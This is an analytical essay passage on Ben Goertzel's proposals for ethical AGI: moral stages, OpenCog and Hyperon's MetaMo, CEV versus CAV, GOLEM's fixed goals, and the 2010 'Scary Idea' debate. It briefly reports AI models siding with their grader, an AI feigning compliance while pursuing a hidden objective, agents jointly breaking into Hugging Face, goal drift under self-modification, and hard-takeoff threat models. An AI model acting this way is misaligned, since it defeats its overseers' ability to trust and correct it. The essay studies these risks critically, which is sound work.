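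| Sensorimotor | Feeling what another feels | Seeing someone's emotion activates related knowledge |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoned judgment | Programmers supply principles, or it finds them in its experience |
| Procedural (skills) | Good habits | It reuses behavior that worked in similar cases |
| Attentional | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical question | It learns which knowledge has mattered before |
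| Intentional (goals) | Managing its own aims, such as deciding when ends justify means | It states some goals in logic and forms others by habit |

Neither version specifies how much integration is enough, so a teacher could not use "deep and rich integration" to decide whether a system was ready for more freedom.

### One dilemma at each stage

Suppose a household robot looks after a widower with a heart condition. He has stopped taking his pills and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. The robot agrees. A week later, she asks the robot whether her father is taking his pills.

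A pre-ethical robot has no settled view of anyone's interests. If answering questions has usually earned it approval, it tells her. If the father looks upset, it may keep quiet, then do the opposite the next day.

A conventional robot knows that people should keep promises and should not lie. It can see that the father would feel betrayed, and it looks for a rule. If the care agency requires robots to report missed medicine, it reports him. Without such a rule, it has no good way to choose between keeping the promise and telling the truth.

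A mature robot considers what would happen if every care robot gave away secrets, or if they all let patients come to harm. It might decide to keep secrets except when someone's life is in danger. It can sympathize with the daughter even though it has never had a parent to lose. Despite the father's distress, it tells him that it cannot keep this promise.

An enlightened robot also questions its own motives, asking whether it favors honesty here only because its teachers praised honesty. It finds out why the father stopped taking the pills, and would change its principle for a good enough reason. It may end up doing exactly what the mature robot does.

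The last two robots differ in their reasons, and Kohlberg likewise classified people more by their reasons than by their choices. Stated reasons are a poor test for today's AI, because a language model trained on a lot of moral philosophy can produce the enlightened robot's explanation on request, whatever actually drives its behavior.

Its behavior under instruction is not much better evidence. Goertzel and Pitt wanted OpenCog to begin with a bias toward seeking its teacher's approval. A machine that cared only about approval would also learn its lessons, give thoughtful reasons and seem to mature on schedule. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader show that this worry is not just theoretical. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledged that a system might learn to "simulate compliance while optimizing some latent objective".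 They proposed keeping its motives and decisions in a form that people can inspect. That could work if the recorded motives are the ones that cause the behavior, but the hidden objective they describe would by definition be missing from the record.

The top stage poses another problem, even if the machine is sincere. An enlightened AGI may change its deepest values, breaks laws when it judges that best, and has compassion for all sentient beings, with no special loyalty to humans. If a machine far more powerful than anyone else had these traits, which many would admire in a person, people would have to rely entirely on its judgment, much as they would with Hall's "robotic demigods".

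### Cox's way out of the dilemma

At any stage beyond the first, the robot could also persuade the father to talk to his daughter himself, or ask his doctor about a different pill. The philosopher John Gray Cox thought that standard ethics teaching discourages people from looking for such solutions. His example in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation* (Cox, 2015) comes from Michael Sandel's popular course on justice at Harvard. Sandel asked students whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to get organs for dying patients. One student suggested using one dying patient's organs to save the rest. Sandel called the idea interesting but said it spoiled the point of the example.

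Cox thought it was the kind of thinking teachers should encourage. He pointed out that Kohlberg had also used forced choices to build his theory of moral development, so the criticism also applies to the stages that Goertzel and Bugaj took from him. It applies even more directly to MedEthEx, which could only choose between two actions.

Cox shared Goertzel and Pitt's aim of improving the odds of a Friendly AGI, but wanted to change the ethics it would learn. He proposed three changes:

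- An AGI should work out what to do by negotiating with the people affected, instead of deriving the answer alone from a principle.
- It should follow a "Rainbow rule", treating others as *they* would want to be treated, because people who apply the Golden Rule tend to assume that everyone shares their tastes.
- It should regard objectivity as taking in all sides of a question, and should not expect to find universal moral laws resembling Newton's.

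The Rainbow rule is an improvement for a machine whose needs may be nothing like a human's. Cox acknowledged that it is not enough, since negotiators can agree to something that harms people who are not part of the negotiation. He also discussed the ancient Athenians, who demanded total surrender from the weaker island of Melos and offered no moral justification. An AGI could be an excellent negotiator and still behave like Athens. Cox hoped that training it in dialogue would make it take people seriously, but he explained no better than Hall why the stronger side should keep talking once it can take what it wants.

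He saw another problem that most writers on Friendly AI passed over. A truly ethical AGI might oppose human interests, because humans often treat each other and the environment badly. He answered that people would have to become more ethical too. More practically, he drafted a US law that would make AI researchers publicly consider how their work might affect safety, modeled on the environmental impact statements required for government-funded projects. The law would not require anyone to define Friendliness first, which was a difficulty for Hibbard's proposed regulator.

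### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt did not expect anyone to guarantee that an AGI would be Friendly. A proof would need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness and, probably, a formal description of the world the AGI acts in. So they looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely. The last column of the table gives the concern each proposal mainly addresses.

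| Proposal | How it should help | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Build in the capacity for every kind of ethical knowledge | The AGI can judge, feel and form good habits as people do | Machine ethics |
| Teach it ethics in rich interaction, stage by stage | Lessons match what it can understand | Machine ethics |
| Give it a stable hierarchy of goals | Its aims are clearer than a human's and harder to lose | Friendly AI |
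| Keep early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved | Others can notice if it starts to go wrong | Takeoff |
| Link it to the "Global Brain", meaning people and their computers as one system | It learns from many people and can collect their values | Friendly AI |
| Help people with opposing views reach agreement | The AGI gets goals that most people can accept | Friendly AI |
| Create a community of AGIs | The others can correct one that goes astray | Takeoff |
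| Advance AGI software and ethical theory together | Theorists can learn from each new system | Takeoff |
| Develop AGI sooner | Progress is slower while computers are weaker | Takeoff |

The two proposals from machine ethics would make sense for a machine no smarter than a child, while the four about takeoff matter only if a machine can become smarter than its makers. In a paper on safety engineering for AGI, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) treated this distinction between machines below, at and above human level as essential, citing Hall. The list combining both kinds of proposal is the closest any of the four builders came to a joint program for the two fields.

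Yet little of the list's content came from machine ethicists. Goertzel and Pitt shared their questions, and agreed with Wallach and his co-author Colin Allen that machines need both explicit principles and learning from experience. But their account of how to teach a machine came mostly from psychology and Goertzel's own earlier papers.

Goertzel had moved closer to Yudkowsky on goals. In 2002 he had said that putting Friendliness at the top of an AI's goals was unworkable. He and Pitt now recommended explicit top goals chosen with human-friendliness in mind, from which the system would derive its subgoals. These goals would direct a "significant percentage" of its activity, leaving room for spontaneous behavior. One top goal would be to understand the other top goals better.

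To make a goal harder to delete, they suggested spreading it across a network of related concepts. If the goal itself disappeared, the related concepts might keep steering the system in the same direction. But Goertzel had argued in 2002 that a concept's meaning changes whenever the concepts related to it change, so spreading a goal across a large network would also expose it more to value drift.

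For the early period of self-improvement, they wanted an AGI with a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself. They noted that this was almost the opposite of *boxing*, or sealing an AGI off from the world. Consultation was partly meant to slow the AGI down, but it would also put a careful project at a disadvantage against one that skipped it. They considered an AI Nanny, a powerful AI that holds back further development for a time, as one way to enforce a slower pace.

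Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community of AGIs could not stop a member that underwent a hard takeoff. They hoped a large network would at least be hard for one member to take over, and compared it to Bitcoin, which works as long as most participants follow the rules. This comparison assumes that the members fail independently. But copies of one AI share its flaws, so whatever leads one astray may lead most of them astray. The break-in at Hugging Face, which agents carried out together, gives reason to doubt that AIs can be left to police each other.

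### The case for building AGI in the open, and soon

Goertzel and Pitt also defended OpenCog's decision to publish its code. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They warned that outsiders could seize a closed project, its leaders could become corrupt, or a member could defect for money or power. They expected an open project to get more criticism. Quoting the open-source programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," they argued that outside theorists could find flaws in a published design before it became dangerous.

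The obvious objection was that terrorists could copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt replied that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups can seldom turn new science into working machines. They admitted that nobody could measure how much protection this gave, and said that neither approach was a panacea.

Their reply holds for a textbook but not for a finished AGI that is itself a capable engineer, because that system could supply the skill the terrorists lack. Public review would also reveal less than they hoped. People can read ordinary code and could have read OpenCog's explicit goals, but publishing the billions of numbers in a neural network mainly lets outsiders test and alter it.

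The most serious problem for their plan is that anyone can take an open AGI and remove its goals or retrain it on different lessons. Goertzel and Pitt themselves imagined rival teams working from separate copies of the same code, one building an AI Nanny and the other hurrying toward the singularity. A careful upbringing can't protect people from copies in which someone has undone it. But their warnings about closed groups apply just as strongly now that a few companies control the strongest systems. Openness is most attractive while systems are weak, because criticism is then useful and misuse does limited harm.

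They did not expect governments to settle the matter. After an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made human-level AGI look obviously close, they thought countries would race for the benefits and ignore any ban. Before then, officials could not write a workable ban because nobody could draw a clear line between AGI research and ordinary software. These are good arguments against a ban, but much weaker ones against the monitoring agency that Hibbard wanted.

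The last of the nine proposals is to start developing AGI early, which Goertzel and Pitt themselves called somewhat ironic. They reasoned that hardware and programming tools improve every year, so the same AGI project would go faster the later it began. Starting early would therefore make development slower and give ethical theory more time to keep up.

Suppose a project that starts in 2012 takes 20 years, while one that starts in 2022 with better tools takes 12. The early start produces AGI in 2032 instead of 2034, so ethicists have two fewer years before it arrives, but they can study working prototypes for 20 years instead of 12. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the prototypes teach them about the final system.

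In practice they would have taught less than Goertzel and Pitt hoped, because the strongest AI came from large neural networks, and ten years spent raising an OpenCog agent would have told researchers little about those. The two parts of the plan also conflicted, because open code from an early project helps speed up later projects, including those run by people in a hurry.

Goertzel and Pitt feared that if serious work came too late, people with little interest in ethics would rush ahead with "brute force approaches". The leading companies did rely on enormous amounts of computing power, as Goertzel and Pitt predicted. But several of those companies also employ safety researchers, so the prediction about the people involved was too simple.

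### What OpenCog and Hyperon actually contain

In 2012, OpenCog was still far from the machine Goertzel and Pitt wanted to raise. Its agents controlled characters in a virtual world, where human players were to teach them. The agents' goals came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation and included maintaining their energy, being able to predict the world, and "affiliation", which led them to seek company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness. They were still studying how the goals interacted, and they reported no experiment in teaching the agents ethics.

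A year later, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) wrote in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* that OpenCog embodied "only a percentage" of the design it was meant to implement. They gave ethics its own long chapter, written with Bugaj and Pitt. The chapter, *The Engineering and Development of Ethics* (2014), opens with the complaint that books on advanced AI usually leave ethics to a closing summary. That complaint is fair, but the chapter described more than the software had yet implemented.

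Hyperon is OpenCog's successor, rebuilt around a new programming language called MeTTa and a knowledge store that can be spread over many computers. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) includes a section on achieving beneficial AGI. The most detailed work on Hyperon's motives is a framework called MetaMo. It has two "overgoals", which Mikeda and Goertzel call individuation (staying safe and recognizably the same) and transcendence (exploring and growing). They think individuation alone would make an agent rigid and transcendence alone would make it reckless.

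MetaMo describes an agent's motivational state as its goals together with settings such as arousal and focus, which affect how it pursues them. In each cycle, the agent interprets its situation and decides what to do, and this changes the state. If F is the rule for that change and d measures the distance between two states *x* and *y*, MetaMo requires:

d(F(*x*), F(*y*)) ≤ *c* × d(*x*, *y*) + *ε*, where *c* < 1

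The condition requires any difference between two states to shrink in each cycle, apart from a small allowance *ε*. Suppose a confusing conversation pushes the agent 10 units from where it would otherwise have been. If *c* is 0.8 and *ε* is zero, the gap is at most 8 units after one cycle and about 1.1 after ten. The condition prevents small disturbances from growing into large changes in behavior.

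The same calculation applies to a teacher's correction. If the teacher shifts the agent's state by 10 units but leaves the rule F unchanged, nearly nine-tenths of the correction is gone after ten cycles. To have a lasting effect, a correction must change F itself, and the guarantee does not cover such changes. The guarantee also holds whatever the agent's values are, so it does not show that the state the agent settles into is a good one.

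Mikeda and Goertzel adapted the framework for AI that converses with people. Their agents need competence, less uncertainty, good relationships, care for the user and "legitimacy", meaning ethical and safety limits. An agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range rather than maximizing any of them. This is a sensible precaution against the sort of machine Yudkowsky described to Hibbard. An agent that aims only for enough care for its users has less reason to fill the galaxy with smiling people, though it must still judge correctly what counts as care.

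The agent chooses among possible actions with a scoring rule:

Score(*a*) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (average of the considerations in favor of *a* under goal *i*) × (1 − Dᵢ₁) × (1 − Dᵢ₂) × …

Here wᵢ is the weight of goal *i*, and each D is an objection between 0 and 1. Because the average is geometric, a very low score on one consideration pulls the whole average down. Mikeda and Goertzel say the objections give safety concerns "veto-like force".

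As written, the rule does not always do this. Suppose an agent gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and legitimacy 0.4. One action averages 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for legitimacy, but a full-strength safety objection (D = 1) applies to it under legitimacy. The objection reduces the legitimacy term to zero, but the action still scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A safer action that averages 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.7 for legitimacy scores 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, so the agent picks the unsafe one. The objection works as a veto only if the designers enter it under every goal. This mistake is easy to fix, and it is the sort that testing would expose.

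Mikeda and Goertzel call their work an architectural synthesis, not "a complete implemented system", and say the representation of values and legitimacy needs more formal work. They have not shown that the scoring rule satisfies MetaMo's stability condition. A short notice on the Hyperon forum, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, says MetaMo is designed to ensure "ethical alignment" and links to its code, but gives no test results. The 2026 design does not use the four stages from 2008.

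In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel considered an AGI that rewrites its own goals, which none of the work above addresses. He looked for metagoals, or goals about goals, that would keep a system's other goals stable or slow their change. He wanted the system to preserve "certain critical invariants" while it improved itself, which is close to what Hall sought in 2006.

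### Teaching reasons and teaching cases

Goertzel and Pitt told teachers to explain their decisions as well as reward or reproach the pupil. A reward alone does not show which feature of the case earned it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling pictures, where two different rules fitted every picture. An explanation can settle which rule the teacher meant, but it cannot give the machine the goal of following it.

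They doubted, however, that abstract principles would help a beginner, and thought an AGI would gain little from hearing about justice before it had learned to share with its peers. Yet today's language models, trained on text about justice, can discuss it sensibly without ever having shared anything. One could reply that the models absorbed a great deal of human experience secondhand, from what people wrote about their lives. That would defend the idea that principles need examples behind them, but not that a machine has to live through the examples or meet them in a particular order.

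## Two designs Goertzel offered in place of Friendly AI

Even people who teach a machine well have to decide whose values to teach it, and they need it to keep those values when it rewrites itself. Goertzel proposed a design for each problem on his blog in March 2010, two years before he and Pitt published their nine proposals. To choose the values, he suggested *coherent aggregated volition* (CAV), a way to combine the goals and beliefs people already have. To preserve them, he designed GOLEM, an AI architecture intended to improve itself without changing its goal. In both cases he was responding to work by Yudkowsky, whom he still called a colleague.

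### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky had proposed his own answer to the first problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they wished to be, rather than follow a list of values that programmers might get wrong. It would act on those wishes only where they agreed, and would extrapolate them in the way people wanted.

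Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, recommended the idea to machine ethicists as a way to avoid choosing between moral theories, arguing that an AI should discover the goals people would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky's example was a man called Fred who decides to murder Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

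Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, replaced the murder example with one about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. In fact she reminds him of his mother, and he hopes to become someone who feels no lust. By the same reasoning, marrying Susie is not part of his volition either. Goertzel said he would be very wary of any being that overruled him in this way and told him that this was what he really wanted. He also thought that people should outgrow their illusions for themselves. Fred might also develop in many directions, so someone would have to choose how to average the possible future Freds.

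The marriage example is a little unfair to CEV, because most people would not want an AI to decide whom they marry, and Yudkowsky's formula takes account of how people want the extrapolation done. But it is unclear whether the wishes that count are those of the present Fred or the improved Fred. The present Fred could veto any conclusion he disliked, while the improved Fred might approve of overruling him. The objection about the many future Freds is harder to answer, because two equally careful extrapolations could give opposite results.

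### What people want now

Goertzel used "volition" in its ordinary sense, so Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie. CAV starts from each person's *gobs*, short for "goal and belief set". Goertzel kept goals and beliefs together because what a goal means often depends on what the person believes. A program then searches for a single combined set that does well on four criteria:

- **Consistency:** its goals and beliefs do not contradict one another.
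- **Compactness:** a computer can represent it briefly.
- **Similarity:** on average, it is close to the sets people actually hold.
- **Evidence:** the facts support its beliefs.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose three villagers want an AI to manage their river, and they give these answers:

| | Build a dam? | Keep the fishery? | Would the fish survive the dam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
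| Ruth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |

Suppose also that studies of similar dams suggest the fish would die. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence that they would survive scores 0.1 and the evidence that they would die scores 0.9. Three yes/no questions have eight possible sets of answers, all about equally compact. The four most relevant sets are below, with similarity measured as the share of the villagers' nine answers that each set matches.

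| Combined set | Similarity | Evidence | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam and fishery; fish survive | 6/9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Dam and fishery; fish die | 5/9 | 0.9 | No |
| Fishery only; fish die | 4/9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Dam only; fish die | 4/9 | 0.9 | Yes |

If similarity matters most, the first set scores highest, and the AI builds a dam that kills the fish it should be protecting. Adding the evidence score, multiplied by a weight, to similarity puts both of the last two sets ahead of the first once the weight is above about 0.28. But those two sets tie, and they give opposite instructions about the dam. The second set, which requires two things that cannot both happen, would beat them both unless consistency also had enough weight.

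Ed Porter, commenting on the post, pointed out that CAV also needed to consider how much each goal matters to the people who hold it. If Lena lives off the fishery and the others just want cheaper electricity, her greater stake could break the tie in her favor. Goertzel agreed that such details mattered and said a fuller account would discuss them.

An AI using CEV would predict how the villagers would change. Suppose Omar would give up the dam if he knew it would kill the fish. Ruth wants the fishery closed only because she resents the family that runs it, and she hopes to get over this. If she did, and knew the facts, she would also choose the fish over the dam. The improved villagers all agree with Lena, so there is no tie. But the real Ruth wants the dam built and the fishery closed, and she would get neither.

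The extrapolation might also go much further. If all three would eventually decide that fishing is cruel, the AI would refuse the dam and close the fishery too. None of the villagers wants that combination now. Together with the belief that the dam would kill the fish, it matches only three of their nine answers, the fewest of any set. A defender of CEV could reply that whole communities have been wrong before and that the villagers would approve once they had thought enough. That may be true, but they would have to trust the AI's prediction of their future thinking.

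Goertzel had some indirect evidence that a series of improvements can end far from where it began. He had used a probabilistic reasoning system to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The resulting set was sometimes very different from the original, even when a consistent set existed close to the original. He acknowledged that this process was not quite the same as CEV.

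CAV has the opposite weakness, because it can preserve errors that people share. Goertzel and Pitt compared CAV with CEV using the example of Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. Both methods would leave out the killing, CEV because of Bob's better aspirations and CAV because few other people want it. If most people wanted to kill Martians, CAV might well keep the goal. Its evidence criterion might not help, because a cruel goal need not depend on a false belief.

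Goertzel accepted that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He suggested using only the goals and beliefs people have in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude those they have in a rage but not prejudices they hold calmly.

He also left many settings open, such as how to average and how to weigh the four criteria. He called this a feature because different groups could argue openly about the settings. He suspected that CEV would have just as many once someone specified it precisely, and he was probably right. But the choice of settings can decide whether the village gets a dam, so people using CAV would still have to settle much of the disagreement it was supposed to resolve.

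### Blending views through discussion

By 2012 Goertzel preferred the name *coherent blended volition*. He and Pitt explained that people had mistaken CAV for an average of everyone's views. The mistake was easy to make because average similarity was one of the four criteria. A blend would instead combine the most important parts of different views into something new, and the people involved would have to agree that it included enough of what mattered to them.

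The villagers might settle on a smaller dam that fish can get past, with a cooperative running the fishery. That would give Ruth part of what she wants without anyone having to predict how she might change. This plan was not among the eight combinations, because the villagers had to think of it.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do this work themselves, while CEV left it to software. They drew on a method in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail, which negotiators had used in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully. They saw no strong reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to converge. Discussion might not produce agreement either, and they gave no rule for what an AGI should do in that case. If Ruth refuses any plan that lets the family keep fishing, the villagers have no blend to give the AI.

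Such discussions are also much harder to hold among billions of people. Goertzel and Pitt complained that the internet encouraged short messages and contact with like-minded people. They suggested that an AGI might moderate longer discussions between people who disagreed. But that AGI would influence the choice of its own goals before anyone had good reason to trust it.

In 2010, a commenter named Tim Tyler raised a similar problem when he asked what would happen if AGI arrived before the brain scanners that Goertzel hoped would reveal people's goals. Goertzel answered that an AGI that generally wanted to please people might develop the scanners itself. Tyler replied that this assumed a solution to the problem CAV was meant to solve.

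### GOLEM's fixed goal

Goertzel ended his post on CAV by calling the stability of an AI's goals the main open question about beneficial AGI. Two days later he returned to the question in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010), which discussed Yudkowsky's hope for an AI that people could prove to be Friendly. Yudkowsky corrected him in a comment, explaining that he expected the proof to cover the AI's own thinking, not whether the AI would have good effects on the physical world. The proof would show that the AI tried to maximize a certain goal function and would preserve this property whenever it modified itself.

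On 26 March Goertzel (2010) named a similar property, calling a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. He said that making AGI predictably beneficial meant solving two problems, giving the system the goal of being beneficial and making it steadfast. Goertzel still doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, but he now agreed with one of the institute's main points, that keeping an AI's goals stable was a separate and important problem. In 2004 Yudkowsky had listed self-modification without an invariant target among the easy ways to build something that would wipe out humanity.

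Goertzel's proposed solution was GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. In *GOLEM* (2014), he gave an "informal but careful argument" that it might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. Developers could build it around various AI systems, including OpenCog. Goertzel listed its parts in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The last column below describes the "fixed" version, which he thought more suitable for proofs of safety.

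| Part | What it does | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Controls the system's actions | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that score well on a given measure | Yes |
| Memory Manager | Decides which records to keep | Yes |
| Historical Repository | Stores past actions, internal states and observations | Only its contents |
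| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible futures by how well they fulfill the goal | No |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have predicted the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find better parts | No |

Suppose the villagers give GOLEM the goal of keeping the fishery healthy. One cycle of self-revision could go as follows:

1. The Operating Program manages the river, and the Memory Manager stores records of what happens.
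2. The Searcher proposes new Predictors. The Tester checks them against the stored records, and the Metaprogram adopts one that does better than the current Predictor.
3. The Searcher proposes new Operating Programs. The Predictor estimates what each would lead to, and the Goal Evaluator scores those futures.
4. The Metaprogram installs the program with the best overall score. It also looks for a better Searcher and Memory Manager to use in the next cycle.

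Step 3 uses the expected utility formula with programs in place of actions:

score of program *P* = Σ Pr(*W* | *P*) × G(*W*)

The Predictor supplies Pr(*W* | *P*), the probability that running *P* will lead to the future world *W*. The Goal Evaluator supplies G(*W*), the value of that world.

Suppose a healthy fishery is worth 1 and a dead one 0. A current program with a 70% chance of keeping the fishery healthy scores 0.7, so a new program with a 90% chance would replace it. A third program would change the goal to *reporting* a healthy fishery, which it could do every time. But if the fishery has only a 5% chance of staying healthy under that program, the program scores 0.05 and GOLEM rejects it. Yudkowsky had illustrated the same reasoning with Gandhi.

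### The cost of checking everything

In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel described GOLEM as the AI he would ideally build if computing power were unlimited. He was unsure whether it would ever be feasible.

A world described by 100 yes/no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A computer that scored a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to score them all once, and GOLEM has to compare many programs. A practical version would have to consider only some of the possible futures. The system could then adopt programs that worked against its goal in futures it had not checked, even though the goal in the Goal Evaluator had not changed.

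Goertzel also said that pursuing explicit goals takes much more computation than many other intelligent processes. He therefore expected practical AIs to rely partly on processes that no explicit goal controlled, and thought this might cause them to drift away from some goals. If he was right, GOLEM's strict dependence on its goal helps it keep that goal but also makes it need much more computation.

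Even so, Goertzel told Muehlhauser that GOLEM was greater progress toward Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published. GOLEM specifies which parts may change and what tests they must pass, which is outside CEV's scope. But his argument for GOLEM's safety was informal, and he had no working system to test it on.

### Where the fixed parts may not be enough

Even with unlimited computing power, GOLEM would depend on its Predictor. Suppose the Searcher examines a million programs, ten of which are excellent. The Predictor gives those ten the top score, but mistakenly gives the same score to about 100 bad programs, or one in 10,000 of the rest. A program picked at random from the top scorers then has a ten in eleven chance of being bad. The Tester might not catch the mistake, because it can check predictions only against the past, and the system may never have run a program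 of that kind.

An idea in Goertzel's post of 14 March might help. He proposed that a system should pursue its goal while also making it as simple as possible to estimate whether it will succeed. A GOLEM with this extra aim would prefer programs whose effects were easier to predict. It would also have to reject some better but more complicated programs, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give simplicity.

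The Goal Evaluator has a different problem. Its code stays the same, but new Predictors may describe the world in new terms. The original goal may then lose its meaning, as Hall had warned in 2006.

GOLEM also does not specify which goal to choose. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel called reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse a stupid goal and suspected that no highly intelligent real-world system could be strictly obsessed with it. Yet a fixed GOLEM would protect that goal just as it would any other.

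Goertzel wanted CAV to supply a better goal, but the two designs do not fit together easily. If GOLEM's goal comes from what people want today, it will preserve today's mistakes permanently. Goertzel wanted CAV to evolve along with humanity, so the goal could be to satisfy whatever people want at the time. But then the AI could succeed by changing people until they wanted something easy to provide. Hibbard guarded against this in 2012 by making his AI use the values people held when it started, but that would again make the mistakes of that time permanent.

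### Letting the goal change

Goertzel also described an "adaptive" GOLEM in which every part can change, including the Goal Evaluator, which had made the original design steadfast because it was fixed. The adaptive version would learn more freely. He thought it had ethical advantages too, because it seemed peculiar for much less intelligent beings to constrain an advanced mind forever. In a passage quoted in *OpenCog Hyperon*, he said his intuition was that if a system like this tended toward any particular kind of goal, it would be a compassionate one.

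His own later work gives little reason for confidence. Goertzel (2020) used a partly mathematical argument to suggest that an extremely powerful AI that had modified itself many times might keep the spirit of its goals from then on. But he knew of no reason to rule out radical drift in an AI that started with goals much like a human's, and people would most need their values to survive during those early rounds of self-modification.

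An AI may also have good reasons to change its goals on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, considered an AI whose utility function others can at least partly observe. Changing that function might help it to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail. Suppose a rival is considering a threat to poison the river unless GOLEM hands over half the catch. If GOLEM could visibly make itself unwilling to give in to threats, the rival might not make one, and the fishery would be safer, judged by GOLEM's original goals.

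This is a serious problem for the Gandhi argument, which assumes that changing an AI's values always leads to a worse outcome by the values it has now. A GOLEM with a fixed goal would keep that goal but might do badly against rivals that could adjust theirs, while an adaptive GOLEM could change its goal and might then have no reason to change it back.

### Self-improving agents since GOLEM

Some AI agents now rewrite parts of their own code, though in a simpler way than GOLEM. Goertzel had compared his ideas with the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical system that modifies itself only when it can prove the change will increase its expected utility. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) explains that practical agents use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modifies its source code and uses benchmark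 results to select among the new versions. A higher score alone does not show that a new version is safe, or that it has improved at anything outside the test.

In these agents, the benchmark fills the same role as GOLEM's Goal Evaluator, but it measures success at tasks, which may have little to do with what people value. A fixed benchmark could keep the agents pursuing the wrong goal indefinitely.

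*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a compromise between GOLEM's fixed and adaptive versions. Its evaluators stay frozen during a period called an epoch and can change between epochs. The paper proves that if everything affecting an agent's score stays fixed within an epoch, each agent has a fixed chance of success on each task during that epoch. Old and new test results from the same epoch are therefore comparable, and the search has a stable target. But the proof covers only one epoch at a time. If each new evaluator differs slightly from the last, the system could pass every test and still end up pursuing something its builders never wanted.

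## Goertzel's 2010 attack on the "Scary Idea"

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel was still an adviser to the Singularity Institute and agreed with it that keeping an AI's goals stable was a serious problem, but some of its admirers wanted him to stop work. After he blogged about OpenCog, people influenced by the institute filled the comments, writing that they hoped the project would fail before it killed everybody. In the essay that IEET reprinted, he wrote that one of them had said anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being 100% sure of its safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct tie to the institute, but others made similar comments in public and by email. More people then wrote to ask what he thought of the institute's position.

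Goertzel answered on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that if people move toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or a close equivalent, the result is "highly likely" to be "an involuntary end for the human race". The word "involuntary" matters because Goertzel hoped to become something more than human and wanted others to have the same choice. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could too. But he disputed that this outcome was "highly likely", and he objected to the demand for a proof.

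### Four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and said he had found no clear argument for the idea. He therefore put one together from what people around the institute had said and written. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
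3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that nobody had proved Friendly would very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. A user called ciphergoth posted extracts on LessWrong, and a long dispute followed in the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One reader found it odd that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument, since it matched what they had been seeing on the site.

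Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, though he considered the opposite just as likely. A commenter who had presented work with Hall at the 2009 AGI conference argued that an AGI without empathy would miss the endless gains from cooperation and so be less intelligent than it could be. Another commenter, pjeby, asked how much empathy people have for an *E. coli* bacterium, arguing that people can grow more bacteria whenever they want them, and that a superintelligence with a use for humans could simply store their DNA.

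The bacterium is a good answer to the hope that intelligence will bring kindness by itself, but nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. Airplane parts bolted together at random would not fly, and we can infer very little from that about the safety of airplanes. How close designers can get to what they intend, and whether that is close enough, matters much more.

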